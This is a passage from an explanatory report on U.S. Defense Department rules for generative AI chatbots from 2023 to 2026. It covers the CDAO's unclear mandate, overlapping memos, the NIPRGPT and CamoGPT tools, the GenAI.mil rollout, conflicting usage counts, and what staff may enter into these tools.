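- a charter defining the CDAO's role, which had been due in June 2022;
- an instruction setting out department policy on data and AI.

The inspectors also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organizations merged into the CDAO in 2022. The drafts would cancel or absorb only six of them. The inspectors concluded that the CDAO's responsibilities were unclear to the rest of the department, which might not be getting the full benefits of AI. They recommended that the office publish the plan, review the old documents and approve the charter and instruction.

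The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it disputed part of the finding. John Turner, its acting deputy for policy, replied that the office already had guidance for carrying out the strategy, and that the guidance did not need its own signature because the strategy was signed. Turner dated the guidance March 12, 2023, eight months before the strategy. He probably meant 2024, since officials had told the inspectors that the head of the CDAO reviewed a draft in March 2024. On AI policy, Turner conceded that the inspectors had made "a credible claim" but wanted the report to blame the department's "siloed structure". The inspectors declined, saying they had no evidence for that explanation.

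The DoD Inspector General closed the recommendation on the plan after the CDAO supplied a final version, but left the other open pending the charter and the general instruction on data and AI. The reference list in the public affairs instruction, compiled in July 2025, dates the charter November 18, 2024, four days after the inspectors' report, but does not include the general instruction. Its absence may help explain why the rules on chatbots consisted mostly of memos, which are quicker to issue than an instruction but leave readers less certain which one is current.

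### Which rules apply in late 2026

| Document | Staff it covers | Likely standing |
|---|---|---|
| Navy Department memo, September 2023 | Navy and Marine Corps | Superseded by December 2024 |
| Interim guidance, autumn 2023 | Whole department | Unclear; the July 2024 memo probably took its place |
| Army memo, June 2024 | Army, including Guard and Reserve | In force until the Army replaces it, rescinds it or moves it into a regulation |
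| Guidelines and Guardrails memo, July 2024 | Whole department | Current in July 2025, when the public affairs instruction relied on it |
| Marine Corps guidance, December 2024 | Marine Corps | Current in January 2026 |
| DoD Instruction 5400.19, July 2025 | Public affairs staff | In force from July 28, 2025 |

The status of the two oldest documents is the hardest to determine. The U.S. Marine Corps guidance of December 2024 marks the Navy memo "superseded". It also takes definitions from a "DON Guidance on the Development and Use of GenAI" (DON is the Department of the Navy), which could be the replacement. However, the letter used to cite that document matches an unrelated 2021 memo in the reference list, and nothing on the list has the DON guidance's title.

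Marine messages still cited the old Navy memo. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cited it on December 30, less than four weeks after the guidance. In January 2026, another Marine message cited both the memo and the interim guidance as grounds for moving general chatbot use to GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform of approved commercial chatbots. Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, an undated online guide for Marines, also lists both among its sources.

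The January message is weak evidence that either document is still in force. Both documents predate GenAI.mil by about two years, so neither could have ordered a move to it. The same two references appear at the top of the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), which the January message replaced, so someone probably copied them from there. The "superseded" label is more persuasive because whoever applied it had to decide whether the memo was still in force.

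No public document rescinds the interim guidance, but the Marine guidance and the public affairs instruction both cite the Guidelines and Guardrails memo and omit the interim guidance. If the memo did replace the interim guidance, the notice may be in the memo itself, which is not public.

In the department's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, but he set no deadline and named none of the generative AI memos (Department of War, 2026). He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute. The board could therefore waive parts of a memo in a particular case while the memo remained in force.

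Later guidance has dealt with matters other than what staff type into AI tools. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported in October on a memo about what the department buys. A product's name also no longer reliably shows which rules apply. In 2023 the Navy Department advised against using ChatGPT for operational work. Since August 31, 2026, staff have had a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for work with controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*.

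The department's 2020 instruction and the government-wide notice of March 2026 both prohibit entering CUI in public chatbots, so the doubts about the memos don't affect that ban. They do matter for internal material that isn't designated CUI. A published rule bars press officers from entering such material in public tools. Whether an analyst or a supply clerk may do so could depend on a July 2024 memo that they have to request in writing.

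## Approved chatbots in place of public ones, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, the task force's final report recommended expanding NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two chatbots that had already been running for months. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built NIPRGPT, and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center had built CamoGPT. There is no public evidence that the task force helped with either. A year later the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform of commercial chatbots for its whole workforce. It then shut down NIPRGPT, while the Army kept CamoGPT for research.

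### NIPRGPT, the Air Force's experiment

AFRL and the Department of the Air Force's chief information officer announced NIPRGPT on June 10, 2024. Airmen, Guardians, civilian employees and contractors could log in with a Common Access Card, their standard identity card. The chatbot ran on NIPRNet and accepted only unclassified information. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, leaders wanted a secure tool to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorized ones.

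The Air Force never disclosed which models produced the answers. They were customized versions of publicly available models and reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

AFRL's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024) described the chatbot as an "experimental bridge" to use while industry's products matured. That November, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, called it "at its heart, a research experiment" in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. The laboratory wanted to learn how staff would use such a tool, and found that they mostly used it to summarize and draft documents and to get help with code. It also found that neither its own computers nor its commercial suppliers had enough capacity to meet demand.

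Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system when commercial ones existed. The closest thing to a public answer came from Bullock, who said the laboratory did not expect NIPRGPT to last and hoped commercial products would "vastly surpass" it. When users asked for more features, the staff sent them to vendors. The complaint was partly fair, since the laboratory was giving away something that companies sold. But the laboratory had adapted existing models, which cost far less than training its own.

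Users had no privacy on NIPRGPT. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) warned them that the government routinely monitored communications and could use anything stored on the system for any authorized purpose. Switching from ChatGPT to NIPRGPT kept an airman's prompts out of a vendor's public service but allowed the airman's employer to read them.

AFRL said more than 80,000 airmen and Guardians tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and an Air Force spokesperson put the final total at 700,000 people across the department. Both figures count everyone who ever used it, so they don't measure repeat use.

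### CamoGPT and the Army's other tools

The Army center began work on CamoGPT in fall 2023 and deployed it the following spring, according to *Army Intelligence* (Comanse 2025), an article in an Army magazine. The team consisted of three service members, four contracted developers and a contracted technical lead. Aidan Doyle, one of its data engineers, said the team hosted published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. It trained none of its own. Anyone can download and run such models, so the Army could run them on its own systems without sending each prompt to the company that made the model.

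CamoGPT ran on SIPRNet as well as NIPRNet, so unlike NIPRGPT it could handle some classified information. It could also draw on Army doctrine and training materials. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users in total. Earlier that year, Doyle had given a figure of about 4,000 daily users in WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*.

WIRED reported that the Army was using CamoGPT to review training materials for content on diversity, equity and inclusion, including references to race and gender. Other uses included translation and writing training programs. Approving a type of information for entry into a chatbot does not ensure that the output is accurate. Training manuals may be safe to enter into CamoGPT, but a language model can still pick out the wrong passages, so a person has to check its selections. The Army's 2024 memo had made users responsible for that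 check.

The Army also bought access to commercial models. In September 2024 it added Ask Sage, Nicolas Chaillan's product, to its own cloud, starting with 400 accounts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army implements generative AI platform to cArmy cloud environment*. The company said staff could use the Army version for data up to IL5, which includes controlled unclassified information (CUI). A year earlier, the department had approved Ask Sage only for information releasable to the public.

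### The Army blocks NIPRGPT

In March 2025 the Center for Army Lessons Learned was still recommending both NIPRGPT and CamoGPT to soldiers. Pharathikoune (2025), in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, suggested using them to predict equipment failures and compare plans if an expert reviewed every answer. One sample prompt asked for a division's ammunition allocation and its high-value targets. With real data, such a prompt could easily contain classified information, which NIPRGPT could not take.

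The following month, the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data governance. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud agency, said the Army was moving from experiments to regular use and wanted "guardrails in place for how we're doing AI for real", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told Breaking Defense (2025) that NIPRGPT was not the only tool affected. He stressed that staff who use AI must still keep records and answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many government documents. If an officer drafts a decision with a chatbot, the exchange may be a record that the Army has to find later, which is harder when another service's laboratory runs the chatbot as an experiment.

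The Army's own replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, offered staff a choice of commercial models. Breaking Defense reported that the Army blocked NIPRGPT after the Workspace went online in May, but Garciga dated the decision to April. Soldiers may therefore have lost NIPRGPT before the Workspace was ready, though they still had CamoGPT.

The task force's report had called for approvals that would apply across the whole department, but about four months later the block made a chatbot that one service had authorized unavailable on another's network. The CDAO later endorsed the Army's Workspace for joint headquarters worldwide.

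### GenAI.mil and the order to use it

The department launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its only chatbot. Staff logged on that morning to a pop-up message reading "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official told a reporter that colleagues had wondered if someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth, the secretary of war, then sent the workforce a message confirming that the platform was genuine and telling all staff to start using it at once. He wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (quoted in Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

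The department had urged its components in 2023 not to ban generative AI, and its leader was now telling everyone to use it daily. The Pentagon's research and engineering office was in charge of the platform, and Task Force Lima had closed a year earlier.

The department argued that staff would work faster and that the country would outpace its adversaries. Its launch announcement described the platform as a way to build an "AI-first" workforce (War Department, 2025). By June 2026, the department was reporting that staff had cut many tasks "from months to days", but it did not say which tasks or how it had measured the time saved.

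Some early users were enthusiastic. An infantry corporal described writing whole sets of standard procedures with the chatbot's help and winning praise from superiors, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. A senior Army official considered Gemini one of the best models the department had supplied, if not the best.

Others objected to how the platform was introduced. DefenseScoop's sources said the department had issued no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until someone explained which tasks it was for. Several people wanted to know who could read their prompts and whether the vendor would train its models on them. The office in charge did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions before publication.

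A defense official objected to how Gemini on GenAI.mil retrieves information. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Users of the department's earlier chatbots could choose which documents the software searched. The official said Google's version also drew on stored web pages by default, which was "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needed verifiable sources. Users could turn this off, but the official doubted that beginners would know to look for the setting. Google confirmed the use of retrieval and supplied a document about how it selects material, but did not answer specific questions.

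These mostly anonymous interviews cannot measure how common each opinion was. But the complaint about guidance is persuasive because it doesn't depend on the model's quality. Hegseth had ordered people to use a tool before they knew which work it suited.

### Closing one chatbot and keeping another

NIPRGPT closed on December 31, 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil launched. The CDAO directed users to export or recreate any critical content that existed only in NIPRGPT and store it in official repositories, DefenseScoop reported, but the Air Force provided no export tool. People had begun keeping real work in an experiment, which was the records problem Garciga had raised. One official complained that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT.

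The Army kept CamoGPT, but a spokesperson said in January 2026 that the tool was returning to research and development, including tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with less direction from the user. For everyday work, soldiers could use GenAI.mil or the Army's Workspace, which by then offered more than 23 models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out*.

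The Marine Corps and the Navy Department issued firmer instructions that month. On January 21 the Marine Corps announced that it would move duplicative, general-purpose use of generative AI to GenAI.mil. Commands would need approval from the deputy commandant for information to build or buy a separate tool. However, Marines could keep using CamoGPT and other systems that met government requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine was therefore wrong to describe GenAI.mil the following month as the only approved platform.

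According to *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026), the Navy Department's memo of January 28 went further by making GenAI.mil the mandated platform and giving all commands until April 30 to move to it. Commands also had 15 days to report every generative AI tool they had or planned, on both classified and unclassified systems.

The Marine Corps is part of the Navy Department, so after April one document allowed Marines to use CamoGPT while another required them to move off it. The Marine notice covered general-purpose use, and the Navy memo was probably aimed at the same use, because GenAI.mil could not replace CamoGPT on classified networks. The full memo may make its scope clear, but Edwards's summary does not.

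By early February, every military service except the Coast Guard had adopted GenAI.mil as its preferred platform, DefenseScoop reported. The Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime, was developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton.

### ChatGPT and Grok arrive, Claude does not

The department announced on February 9, 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to the platform, and some reports soon described it as already there. Work on a version for CUI had only begun that month. In June an OpenAI official expected that version in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), but staff could not use it until August 31. Grok, from Starshield AI, became available the same day, although reports from early 2026 had also listed it as an addition.

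The department had also planned to include Claude. According to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), Anthropic wanted contract terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The department demanded access for any lawful purpose. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the department in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a designation made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

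The department gave little public explanation of what work the new tools were for. The announcement of ChatGPT Mil, its version of ChatGPT, mentioned planning, policy, logistics and administration. For its article *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, NOTUS asked whether this covered military planning, intelligence analysis or targeting. An official replied only that the platform's tools could handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5), without saying what staff could do with that information.

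### What staff may enter

GenAI.mil accepts controlled unclassified information (CUI), which staff must never put in a public chatbot. This also removes most of the doubt about whether staff may enter unmarked internal emails and unfinished briefings, which are less sensitive than CUI.

The Marine and Navy notices still exclude personally identifiable information and protected health information, and the Marine notice also excludes classified information. The first two exclusions are awkward because much personal and health data is itself CUI. A Marine who knows only that the platform is "approved for CUI" could easily break the rule by uploading a medical roster.

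They also conflict with some of the most popular uses. Troops told DefenseScoop they were using GenAI.mil for awards packages and performance reviews, which are about named people. A supervisor could leave out the name and other identifying details and add them back afterward, but DeLaCerda's doubts about removing details from prompts apply here too.

An approved platform also does not solve the problem of classification by aggregation, in which harmless items become sensitive when combined. The platform keeps users' chat histories, and Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells military AI, warned that people naturally paste in planning details and internal emails to get better answers. It is a real improvement that a public vendor no longer holds these chats, but the combined prompts of many units could still reveal something classified on a system authorized only for unclassified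 information.

In May 2026 the department announced a separate effort to put commercial models on classified networks too, for uses that included decision-making by troops. Until staff have those models, an officer who wants to use generative AI on a secret report needs CamoGPT on SIPRNet or another system approved for secret material.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

Officials have published several counts that measure different things. A Pentagon official gave DefenseScoop the February total, the War Department published the June total, and MeriTalk took the August figure from the announcement of Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, for the daily figure. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the weekly figure to the department's top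 AI officer.

| Date in 2026 | Number of people | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Everyone who had used it so far |
| June | More than 1.6 million | Everyone who had used it so far |
| August 31 | More than 1.7 million | Everyone who had used it so far |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People using it nearly every day |
| Reported September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in a single week |

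The weekly figure of 2 million is hard to reconcile with the total of 1.7 million that Mazol gave in the same week, because a platform cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol may have been repeating the August total, which could have been out of date after ChatGPT arrived. Or the weekly count may include some people twice, for example if they used both Gemini and ChatGPT. Until the department explains its method, the weekly figure is weaker evidence than the totals.

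Reports have also confused total users with daily users. In June, DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform. Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) gave the same number as daily users, three times Mazol's later estimate.

The starting figure of 80,000 is also doubtful. Constantin dated it to the launch of GenAI.mil, and Mazol to the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025. But NIPRGPT alone had passed 80,000 users by September 2024 and reached 700,000 before it closed. If 80,000 was the number of regular users, it should be compared with Mazol's 500,000, which would make the increase sixfold rather than twentyfold. Either way, GenAI.mil reached more people in two months than NIPRGPT had in 18 months.

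Growth has brought back the shortage of computing capacity that AFRL faced in 2024. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September 2026 that the department and industry lacked the capacity to put AI into everything. He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each task to cut the cost of running them.

### Public chatbots after GenAI.mil

No public document shows whether the department blocks ChatGPT and other public chatbots on all its networks. The Army blocked NIPRGPT, so a service can block a chatbot. But some troops told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that they had previously used only public chatbots for administrative work, and one official worried that protected data had spilled into them. The troops did not say whether they had used government computers or their own phones, which a network block would not affect.

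GenAI.mil gives these people less reason to use a public chatbot, which was the aim of expanding the earlier tools in the task force's report. GenAI.mil's effect on spills is unknown because the department has published no count from before or after the launch.

Training has lagged behind access. The Marine notice of January 2026 directed users to self-help materials, and by September the department offered free live and recorded courses for each chatbot. According to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026), basic required training was still in development in December 2026, a year after Hegseth told everyone to log in.
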